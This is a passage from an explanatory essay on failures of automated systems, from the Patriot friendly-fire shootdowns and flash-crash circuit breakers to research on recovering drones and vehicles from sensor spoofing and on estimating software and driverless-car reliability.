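These protections were less independent than they looked. The inquiry thought the missing communications might also explain the missing codes. If so, one late shipment had weakened two of the protections.

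The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, even when they had some time to wait. That training made sense against a real anti-radiation missile, which would have hit them at the end of the minute.

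A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. Nobody was killed.

The Army's response to the loss of the Tornado contributed to the second shootdown. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains that commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level, wanting to prepare to fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby and killed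 the pilot. Hawley believes the missile's own seeker searched for a target, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the aircraft.

US Central Command's findings, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, differ on one point. According to the findings, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and a coordination centre then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In either version, the centre's agreement provided little independent confirmation, because it started from what the battery had reported.

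An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He traces part of the problem to the automatic mode's engagement logic, which came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few friendly objects to hit there, and almost any false alarm was preferable to a miss. Like Ariane 5's alignment routine, the logic was reused from a system it had suited.

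### Two in eleven, or two in millions

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Including the two friendly aircraft they hit, 18 per cent of their 11 engagements were against their own side.

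Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to one per 20,500. Many batteries could observe the same flight, so the Board put the number of opportunities for a mistake in the millions. The error rate was very low, but a high share of the shots were still wrong because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

A weapon's error rate in testing is hard to interpret without knowing how many encounters it will have and with whom. Scharre imagines a weapon that tests have shown to be 99.99 per cent safe in each encounter with friendly forces. Over a million such encounters, it would still attack its own side about 100 times. If the mix of friendly and enemy traffic changes, its attacks can go from mostly right to mostly wrong even though its error rate stays the same.

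After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' use, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more launches. For Scharre, this shows that people who fail to prevent the first mistake can still notice it and halt the system before it repeats the mistake many times.

The events only partly support him. The first precaution, putting launchers on standby, did not prevent the second shootdown ten days later. The stricter rule did prevent further shootdowns, but Hawley points out that it left the Patriots practically unable to fight, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot at it. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

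### Could identical weapons all fail together?

Scharre worries more about a fleet that nobody can halt. He compares four weapons for destroying radars, two of them hypothetical, and asks how much damage each could do if its software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets before someone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
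| Harpy, a missile that circles and searches | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone whose operator approves each attack | A person | Many hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

The table counts one copy of each weapon. An army might launch dozens of Harpys before it learned of the fault, and might be unable to recall them.

Identical software makes matters worse, because a flaw in one weapon is probably in all of them. Scharre argues that people are more varied. One person may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

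Suppose each of 100 crews has a 1 per cent chance of attacking friendly forces in a battle, and their mistakes are independent. On average one crew does so, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Now replace the crews with 100 identical weapons, and suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that they meet a condition that makes them all attack friendly forces. The average number that do so is halved, to 0.5, but whenever the condition occurs, all 100 do. An opponent who can create that condition makes this outcome nearly certain.

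One reply is that people also err, sometimes repeatedly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea and fired at another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter hit all three. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near Iran. Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) reports that another American fighter probably shot it down.

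These cases weaken any claim that a person in control prevents repeated mistakes. They are weaker evidence against Scharre's argument about scale, because each error was confined to a single ship or a small force. The Patriot crews are a better objection to that argument because they had all learned to trust the same software, so their judgements were not independent of it or of one another. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Differences in human judgement protect an army only if people are free to disagree with the machine and know enough to do so.

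Scharre fears that a fleet of fully autonomous weapons could attack its own side. This has not happened yet, so his case is based on reasoning about shared software. That reasoning is strong, given that two healthy inertial units on Ariane 5 ran the same software and shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. We still don't know how likely such a failure is in a fleet of weapons.

A more serious reply is that pausing can be fatal. When many missiles arrive at once, a person cannot approve each interception in time. When Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with an automatic mode for this situation. He accepts the need for this mode and notes that these weapons mostly defend bases and ships with people present who can disconnect them by hand. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot, but accepted that heavy missile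 attacks would require the largely automatic procedure that had worked so badly among friendly aircraft.

A partial solution is to divide the work between a computer and a person. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its computer tracks the incoming rounds, aims, and blocks fire toward friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is real and presses a button to authorise the shot. This keeps one mistake from leading straight to the next, but it works only if the attack leaves the person enough time to act.

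### The flash crash and the referee

Automated trading has a similar problem, since competing programs react to one another faster than people can follow, but it has an authority that can make everyone stop.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program selling a very large number of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market. The program sold a fixed share of recent trading volume and ignored price and time. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. It completed the sale in 20 minutes, when a sale of that size would normally have taken hours.

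The trouble came from the interaction between the programs, none of which had broken down. Nobody could have tested that interaction beforehand because competitors keep their programs secret.

The regulators' account is disputed, and there may also have been an attacker. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and he later pleaded guilty. He had placed large orders he intended to cancel, so that other traders' programs reacted to a supply that did not exist. Financial regulators call this spoofing too. An official at the futures regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that helped to cause the crash. Scharre is more cautious, arguing that several causes combined and that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

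Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds, a very long time for programs that react in milliseconds. The pause let buyers return, and share prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour.

Regulators then extended such halts, known as circuit breakers, to individual shares. Under rules that took effect from 2013, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. The halts add slack to a tightly coupled system by giving people time to find out whether a price reflects news or a malfunction. They don't remove the cause, and Scharre reports that a handful of halts in individual shares occurred on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one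 day in August 2015.

A badly chosen halt can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities suspended it that week. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.

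Even so, a market is easy to pause. A halt binds all traders at once, so none can exploit a competitor's inactivity. Exchanges can also undo mistakes, and after the flash crash they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. An army that stops firing cannot be sure that its enemy will stop too, and it cannot undo a missile strike. As Scharre puts it, war has no arbiter to call a time-out, so each army has to build its own circuit breakers and accept the disadvantage of using them alone.

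### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2012 version aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning an attack on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit.

The 2023 version allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, so the directive does not treat faults as random. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures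 for switching functions on and off, and the design must include protection against tampering and hacking.

A US Defense Department directive requires most new autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and another before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which was the intended role of the Patriot's automatic mode.

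The rule that a weapon must stop or ask when it leaves its limits is the policy's closest equivalent to a circuit breaker, and an opponent can exploit both parts of it. An enemy can stop a weapon by jamming it, because a weapon that cannot ask has to stop. The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that it has left its limits. When the Patriot killed the F/A-18 pilot, the target met its criteria and nothing in its data indicated that it should stop.

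Patriot had been subject to a requirement for "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley says it had little effect on how the Army built or used the system. He found that decision-makers considered it met if someone was sitting at the controls. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves similar room for interpretation. That requirement will mean more where the operator has time to judge, information from a source other than the weapon, and permission to disagree with its output.

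## Recovering while under attack

If an attacker is steering a drone towards a wall, the drone has no time to wait for its operator, and the attacker may control some of its sensors or programs. Every defence against such an attack relies on some part of the drone that the attacker has not reached, and the defences differ mainly in which part they rely on.

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery as bringing a machine's physical state back to a target condition, such as a car parked on the shoulder. The researchers found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023, because most work in the field had concentrated on detecting attacks.

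### Working out which sensors to trust

Averaging sensor readings doesn't protect a machine from a falsified sensor, because the attacker can make that sensor report any value and so move the average as far as they like. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a machine with *q* falsified sensors can determine its true state, such as its position and speed, only if it could still determine that state after losing any 2*q* sensors.

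The number doubles because an attacker could falsify readings in either of two possible states. Suppose the two states would produce the same readings on all but 2*q* sensors. In the first state, the attacker could falsify *q* of those 2*q* sensors to match the second. In the second state, the attacker could falsify the other *q* to match the first. The machine would receive identical data in both cases, so no program could tell them apart.

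In mathematical form, a matrix A turns the machine's state at one moment into its state at the next, and a matrix C turns the state into sensor readings. If *z* is the difference between two possible states, the condition is

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0.

The left side counts the sensors that would show the difference at least once in T rounds of readings.

A drone might have five sensors that each measure its distance from a wall. If an attacker controls at most two of them, 2*q* is 4, and the one sensor left after removing any four still measures the distance. When the true distance is 10 metres, at least three sensors read 10, and no other distance is possible with only two false readings. If the attacker can control three sensors, it can make them read 40 while the other two read 10. The drone would receive the same data if the wall were 40 metres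 away and the attacker had made two sensors read 10. In general, the drone can be sure of the distance only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind reach that limit, but "almost all" refers to matrices chosen without any particular structure, and real machines have structure. A car with one satellite receiver and four wheel-speed sensors also has five sensors, yet it can't tolerate false readings from even one of them if that one is the receiver. Without the receiver, the car cannot determine its position, because the wheel sensors only measure how the position changes. A better controller would not overcome the limit either. For the systems they study, Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the machine stable despite the false readings, the state can also be worked out despite them.

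The exact method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. With five sensors, two of them corrupted, there are 10 pairs to try, but with 50 sensors, 24 of them corrupted, there are about 120 trillion sets. A faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of corrupted sensors. For the five distance sensors, it picks the middle value, as the voting schemes for redundant sensors do. For other machines, it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the exact method.

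The basic result assumes that engineers know how the machine moves, that readings from uncompromised sensors are exact, and that the attacker does not switch sensors. The last assumption is reasonable if capturing another sensor takes much longer than the calculation.

When too many sensors may be giving false readings, the machine can still list the states that fit its data. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) describes these states exactly for one class of systems. If a drone's data place a wall either 10 or 40 metres away, the drone can brake for 10 and be safe in both cases. But if a car may be drifting off either side of a narrow road, a steering correction that saves it in one case sends it off the road in the other. The calculation also takes time, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) identifies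 reconstructing the state as a bottleneck for machines that must respond immediately.

### Lies too small to notice

Many machines check a sensor by predicting its next reading and raising an alarm if the actual reading is too far off. To avoid constant false alarms, the threshold has to exceed the sensor's normal error, so an attacker can alter readings without raising an alarm if the changes are small enough.

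Suppose a drone raises an alarm when its satellite position differs from its predicted position by more than 3 metres. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by 10 metres at once sets off the alarm, but one who increases the shift by a centimetre with each reading, ten times a second, may never do so. The drone bases each prediction on the previous reading, so the prediction drifts with the false position. After 100 seconds the drone is 10 metres from where it should be.

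Comparing data helps a group of drones only if the attack affects them differently. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates an attack that shifts every drone's satellite position together, so the distances between the drones still look right. At 1 centimetre per second, the error reached 3.6 metres in 400 seconds. An independent source of position, such as a camera that recognises the ground below, kept the error to about half a metre. In a separate test, the corrected positions were off by 0.31 metres when a quarter of the drones reported false data and by 2.27 metres when half did, which roughly fits the limit on how many such drones a group can tolerate.

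Lu and colleagues point out that some attacks will evade every detector. Engineers can still limit the damage. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) gives tools for calculating how far a hidden attack can push a machine's estimate of its state, and for designing the machine to keep that distance small. For example, if a hidden attack can never shift a drone's position estimate by more than 2 metres, the drone could stay more than 2 metres from every wall.

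### Getting back before the deadline

Once a machine detects an attack, it must calculate how much time it has to recover. Some recovery methods do this by starting with every position the machine could be in and working out, step by step, where it could go next. The deadline is the earliest time any of these paths reaches an unsafe state. The machine then searches for a series of commands that will bring it to safety before the deadline.

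Suppose a drone is hovering 10 metres from a wall when false position data makes it fly towards the wall at 2 m/s. If the drone takes 3 seconds to detect the attack, it will have covered 6 metres and have 4 left. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 1 metre, so the drone has 3 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to work out a plan and start braking. If detection took 4.5 seconds, the drone would have to brake immediately.

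The drone also has to plan without the sensor that misled it. It can keep a record of its recent position estimates and commands, going back further than the longest expected detection delay. Once it detects the attack, it starts from the last estimate before the attack and calculates where its commands should have taken it since. Wind and small model errors make the result less certain the longer the attack goes unnoticed.

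Methods that accept only a guaranteed plan can fail because of this uncertainty. Suppose the drone is 4 metres from the wall, but its calculated position may be wrong by 3 metres and its speed may be as high as 2.5 m/s. In the worst case, it is 1 metre from the wall and needs about 1.6 metres to stop. No plan is guaranteed to work, so the method returns none, even though the drone actually has enough room to stop.

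In *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Burbano and colleagues propose choosing the commands most likely to bring the machine to safety within the given time, even if success is not certain. They tested the method on a simulated drone, a simulated car and a real robot car. The attacker falsified the drone's height reading to make it land, and steered both cars into the oncoming lane. Detection took 1.5 seconds in each case. A recovery succeeded if the drone returned to within 20 centimetres of its original height or the car reached the shoulder.

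| Recovery method | Simulated drone | Simulated car | Real robot car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal controller with predicted sensor data | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Guaranteed plan before a deadline | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Most probable plan | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Most probable plan, plus sensors known to be honest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The deadline method found no plan for the robot car, which stayed in the oncoming lane under the attacker's control. The drone's zero in the first row overstates its failure, because the drone ended up an average of 42 centimetres from its target height. The cars' failures were more serious. With predicted sensor data, for example, the robot car stopped in the middle of the lane because it calculated that it had already reached the shoulder.

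Planning took less than 9 milliseconds on average on the robot car, which needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. False alarms did not harm the drone, which always returned to its proper height. But the results in the last row of the table assume a detector that can identify which sensors are uncompromised, and all the results assume that something detects the attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) presents the same approach and drone attack, so it is not independent confirmation. The paper lists AI-based recovery that attackers cannot fool with specially designed inputs as an unsolved problem.

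A quick recovery path can expose the system to the attacker again. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) therefore requires the path to avoid both unsafe states and states in which the attacker could interfere again. The path must also avoid any state from which events outside the system's control could lead to either. For example, a drone might have to take a longer route home to stay out of a transmitter's range, leaving less time before its deadline.

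### Accepting a short malfunction

Zhang and colleagues assume that the computer planning the recovery has not been compromised. If an attacker may have taken over some of a machine's computers, Byzantine agreement can mask their false results, but it needs 3*f* + 1 copies of each calculation to tolerate *f* compromised computers. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposes bounded-time recovery, a goal that takes fewer resources to meet. After each new fault, the system may give wrong commands for at most R seconds, and must then work correctly again.

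The idea relies on inertia. A car at 105 km/h whose cruise control wrongly accelerates at 3 m/s² for 50 milliseconds gains only 0.15 m/s. *BTR for CPS* reports a simulation of a car network based on that of a Volvo XC90, in which an attacked cruise control misbehaved for tens of milliseconds before recovering.

The time allowed for each recovery, R, has to be shorter than the time the machine can survive wrong commands, because an attacker who controls several computers can use them one after another. If wrong commands cause damage after D seconds and *f* computers may be compromised, Chen and colleagues recommend setting R to D/*f*. For a machine that can survive 2 seconds of wrong commands and may have two compromised computers, each recovery must take no more than 1 second.

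If up to *f* computers are compromised, detecting a false result requires only *f* + 1 copies of a calculation, each on a different computer, because at least one copy will run on an uncompromised computer and produce a different result. That computer sends the conflicting results to the others as evidence. They repeat the calculation, identify which computer was wrong, and stop using it. If the evidence was false, they exclude the computer that sent it. The remaining computers then switch to a schedule that engineers prepared in advance for that combination of faults. The new schedule may drop less important work, such as an aircraft's in-flight entertainment, to make room for flight control. With this approach, tolerating three compromised computers takes 4 copies instead of 10.

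Cai and Phan (2025), in *GeoShield*, extend the method to systems such as railways, whose parts communicate over unreliable networks. In their simulation, a train travels at 90 m/s (324 km/h) towards an obstacle 10 km away, and a compromised computer in the control centre tells it that it may go 20 km. The driver can see the obstacle from 3 km, but emergency braking at 1.2 m/s² takes

90² ÷ (2 × 1.2) = 3,375 metres,

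so the train hits the obstacle at about 30 m/s. With GeoShield, the train also expects other computers in the centre to endorse the permission in their next regular message. When no valid endorsement arrived, the train reported a fault, and it received a corrected permission 0.98 seconds after the false one. It had travelled only 88 metres in that time, and made up for the delay with a short spell of emergency braking.

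Cai and Phan also simulated the 2011 collision in Wenzhou, China, which killed 40 people. Lightning had cut one train's communications, and a faulty control unit then let a second train onto the same track. In the simulation, the control centre detected within 0.2 seconds that the first train's regular message was missing, and restricted the second train to the track behind the first.

An attacker could exploit this caution by delaying messages until the trains kept stopping. GeoShield compares messages that leave the same region at almost the same time, which should also arrive close together. If one computer's messages often arrive much later than the others', GeoShield temporarily excludes it. In a simulated power grid, a compromised computer delayed three messages in quick succession, but after that it could delay only one in 66 without being caught. Excluding a computer after a single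 late message removed healthy computers too, and sometimes gave their tasks to the compromised one.

Each task runs on only *f* + 1 computers, but each region still needs 2*f* + 1, so the savings are smaller than one would expect from the number of copies. Zyzzyva, an established agreement protocol, used 1.4 to 2.9 times as much processor time as GeoShield when every message arrived, and 4.2 to 6.4 times as much when some did not. GeoShield also assumes that the sensors, motors and network equipment can be trusted, so it would need to be combined with a defence against false sensor data.

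Mobile robots present a further problem because a compromised robot can crash into others even if they ignore its messages. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds two simple chips to each robot, at about €3 apiece. One sits between the sensors and the main computer and certifies the sensor data. The other sits between the main computer and the motors and radio. Each robot logs its inputs and actions, and other robots regularly replay the log to check that the actions follow from the inputs. If a robot does not collect enough approvals in time, its second chip switches it off.

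In a simulation with 25 robots, one compromised robot kept the rest away from their destination by sending false positions. When the robots had the chips, the others briefly lost formation but reached the destination after the compromised robot's approvals ran out. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weaker than hiding the fault completely. The robots in the simulation requested new checks every 4 seconds, and a warehouse robot moving at 8 m/s could travel 32 metres in that time. A jammer could also disable healthy robots, because they switch themselves off when they cannot exchange approvals.

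### Restarting without letting the attacker back in

An attacker who takes over a program usually exploits a flaw in it. A restart removes the attacker's changes, and a machine that restarts on a schedule doesn't have to detect the attack first. But the flaw is still there, so the attacker can send the same input again.

Suppose a program takes 3.56 seconds to restart, and the attacker strikes again half a second later each time. The program then works for only

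0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3.56) ≈ 12 per cent of the time.

Restarting is too slow for many machines. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang measured restart times on a small wheeled robot called Jackal. Restarting its software took 3.56 seconds, and restarting the whole computer took 87.3 seconds. The robot could tolerate an interruption of only about 0.2 seconds before it strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) concludes that restarts are best suited to machines that change slowly and have wide safety margins. A fast or unstable machine would have to restart so often that it could get little work done.

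A system can diversify its software at each restart, for example by rearranging where the program keeps its code and data in memory. An attack that depends on a particular address then fails. *FIRED* (2017) combines this with frequent resets and relies on the machine's inertia to carry it through each one. The resets remove an intruder, and diversification stops the same input from working again. If the machine picks a new arrangement each time from 65,536 possibilities, each attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the right address.

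But the other 65,535 attempts may still crash the program. Li and colleagues object that diversification can stop an attacker from taking control without stopping them from causing repeated crashes. A crash is much better than a break-in for a bank's server, but it may be just as bad for a drone in the air.

The Gecko system closes the route that the attacker used. It divides the program into isolated compartments, and when a detector reports an attack, Gecko traces which compartment received the harmful input. It replaces that compartment with a simpler stand-in and restores the rest of the program from a copy made just after start-up, before any outside input could arrive. It also blocks changes to sensor and motor settings after start-up, so the machine doesn't have to spend several seconds recalibrating.

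Gecko took an average of 15 milliseconds to recover on a simulated drone and 35 on a simulated Jackal. Without it, repeated attacks pushed the drone an average of 40 metres off its path and the Jackal half a metre. With it, both completed their missions normally when the attack came through the user interface, because they could do without that input. Gecko made the programs run about 8 per cent slower.

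Gecko handled the loss of an essential input less well. When it cut off the drone's motion sensors, the drone stayed close to its path but soon had to return and land. The drone completed its mission only when a stand-in replayed sensor data from an earlier flight, which would be a poor substitute in different wind. Li and colleagues point out that restoring the start-up copy in flight is also risky, because that copy records the drone's height as zero. They tested Gecko against flaws they had planted themselves and attacks its detector could recognise, so the results are better evidence of how fast it recovers than of how many real attacks it would survive.

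### Finding the way without satellites

None of these methods can restore a satellite signal that a jammer has drowned out. The usual substitute is inertial navigation, in which the machine measures its own acceleration and rotation and adds up the resulting movements. An attacker cannot jam it by radio, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

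½bt²,

so an error of 0.001 m/s² grows to 1.8 metres in one minute and 180 metres in ten. Inertial navigation can bridge a short gap, but a longer flight needs some way to correct the drift.

A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position by comparing the height of the ground below with a stored map. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that did this in a competition run by the German innovation agency SPRIND. Its flights of more than a kilometre ended because the battery ran low, not because it had lost its position. In a separate test, the experimenters gave the drone a starting position 32 metres from its true one, and it corrected the error by the end of the flight. Accurate position records exist only for tests outside the competition area, so the long flights are weaker evidence of precision. Over open fields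 the drone relied mostly on estimating its own movement, because flat ground looks much the same everywhere on a height map.

Magnetic navigation could work over flat ground or water. Rocks in the Earth's crust cause small local variations in the magnetic field, and an aircraft can estimate its position by comparing its readings with a map of them. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) tests such a method on recordings from a Cessna that flew near Ottawa. At the start of the test periods, the aircraft's inertial system had position errors of 92 to 2,203 metres. The map was accurate to just over 3 nanotesla, in a total field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla. An attacker would find the signal hard to fake from a distance, because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of the distance. Interference from the aircraft's own metal and wiring is a bigger problem,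 so the recordings came from a sensor on a boom behind the tail, and even those readings needed correction.

These methods are also useful while satellite signals are still available. An aircraft that can determine its position independently from satellites, terrain and magnetism can tolerate one false source. But a source can only be used to detect a false position if the discrepancy is larger than the source's own error. If the terrain and magnetic positions are each accurate to 20 metres, an attacker can still shift the satellite position by 10 metres without contradicting them. That may not matter to an aircraft at 800 metres, but it could make a delivery drone crash into a building.

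## Estimating reliability before deployment

Before a machine goes into service, someone has to judge whether its backups and monitors are good enough. Engineers can work out how each part could fail and what would follow, or they can run the whole machine and count its failures. Analyzing the parts misses failures that nobody thought of, and running the whole machine takes impossibly long if failures have to be extremely rare.

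### From the parts to the whole

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail, called its failure modes, and trace what each one would do to the machine. Under NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), they rate every failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood, and the means of detecting or preventing it.

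Suppose a car has two brake channels, either of which can stop it, and a single power supply that feeds both. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the car | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A or B | Does not brake on command | The other channel stops the car | 2 |
| Channel A or B | Brakes without a command | The car slows unexpectedly in traffic | 4 |
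| Power supply | Delivers no voltage | Neither channel works | 5 |

The analysis considers one failure at a time, so it quickly identifies parts like the power supply, whose failure alone disables the brakes. To study combinations of failures, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from one unwanted event and works down to its causes. The car has no braking if the power supply fails, or if channel A and channel B both fail. Each of these two conditions is a minimal cut set, a set of failures just large enough to cause the event.

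If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and the power supply 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing all braking is about

0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000101.

The shared power supply accounts for 99 per cent of the chance of system failure, so a third channel would be almost useless. Giving each channel its own supply would reduce that chance to (0.001 + 0.0001)², or about 0.0000012, if the two halves fail independently. If 5 per cent of each half's failures had a cause that also disabled the other (a beta factor of 5 per cent), the chance would be about 0.00006, more than 40 times higher.

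Real machines have far larger trees. Johnson and colleagues count over 16,000 failure modes for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. Many of them have the same effect, and the fault-handling loop responds to effects, so engineers grouped them into about 1,300 scenarios that could cause the loss of the mission. They then combined similar scenarios into over 100 cases, whose results vary with the phase of the flight.

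Grouping combinations of faults by their effect also shows which type of failure is most likely. Paulos, Tirone and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations*, analyse a thruster with two propellant lines and two valves in each. It leaks if both valves in a line stick open, and it cannot fire if one valve in each line sticks closed. In a simulated three-year mission, the two most frequent combinations caused leaks, but the stuck-closed combinations together caused 64 per cent of the failures.

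The totals are less trustworthy than the rankings, because they depend on when parts tend to fail. Standard software assumes that a working valve is equally likely to fail in any hour, and it estimated a 28 per cent chance that one version of the thruster would fail within three years. The simulation estimated about 0.01 per cent. Paulos and colleagues consider the standard figures unrealistic for long missions, but their model has almost no early failures. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* (Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger, 2025) found "infant mortality", a pattern of early failures, in deep-space satellites as a group, although some subsets mainly wore out.

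Software is even harder to include in a fault tree. Engineers can measure a chip's failure rate on thousands of similar chips, but a software design error is present from the start, and nobody can assign a probability to an error they don't suspect. Engineers therefore rely heavily on testing for software.

### What testing can prove

If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/n. So after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, they can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

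The 95 per cent means that a machine with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this machine is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew about it before the test.

Showing by testing that software meets commercial aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten this to 340 years, but the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

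In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On their fitted curve, each further fix divides the probability by about four.

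A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes. Even if the curve held that far, the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

Testing takes less time for machines that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before one failure at the same target is 1.1 million years for a machine that handles ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that handles one an hour, and 1.3 years for one that handles one a day. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, though probably not in all. Where they can, he warns, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to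 reduce risk.

### The driverless record

Road deaths are more frequent than aviation's one in a billion hours, but still rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles could be enough to test a claim about injuries, which are about 70 times as common.

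One company has since driven almost the first of these distances. Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
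| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

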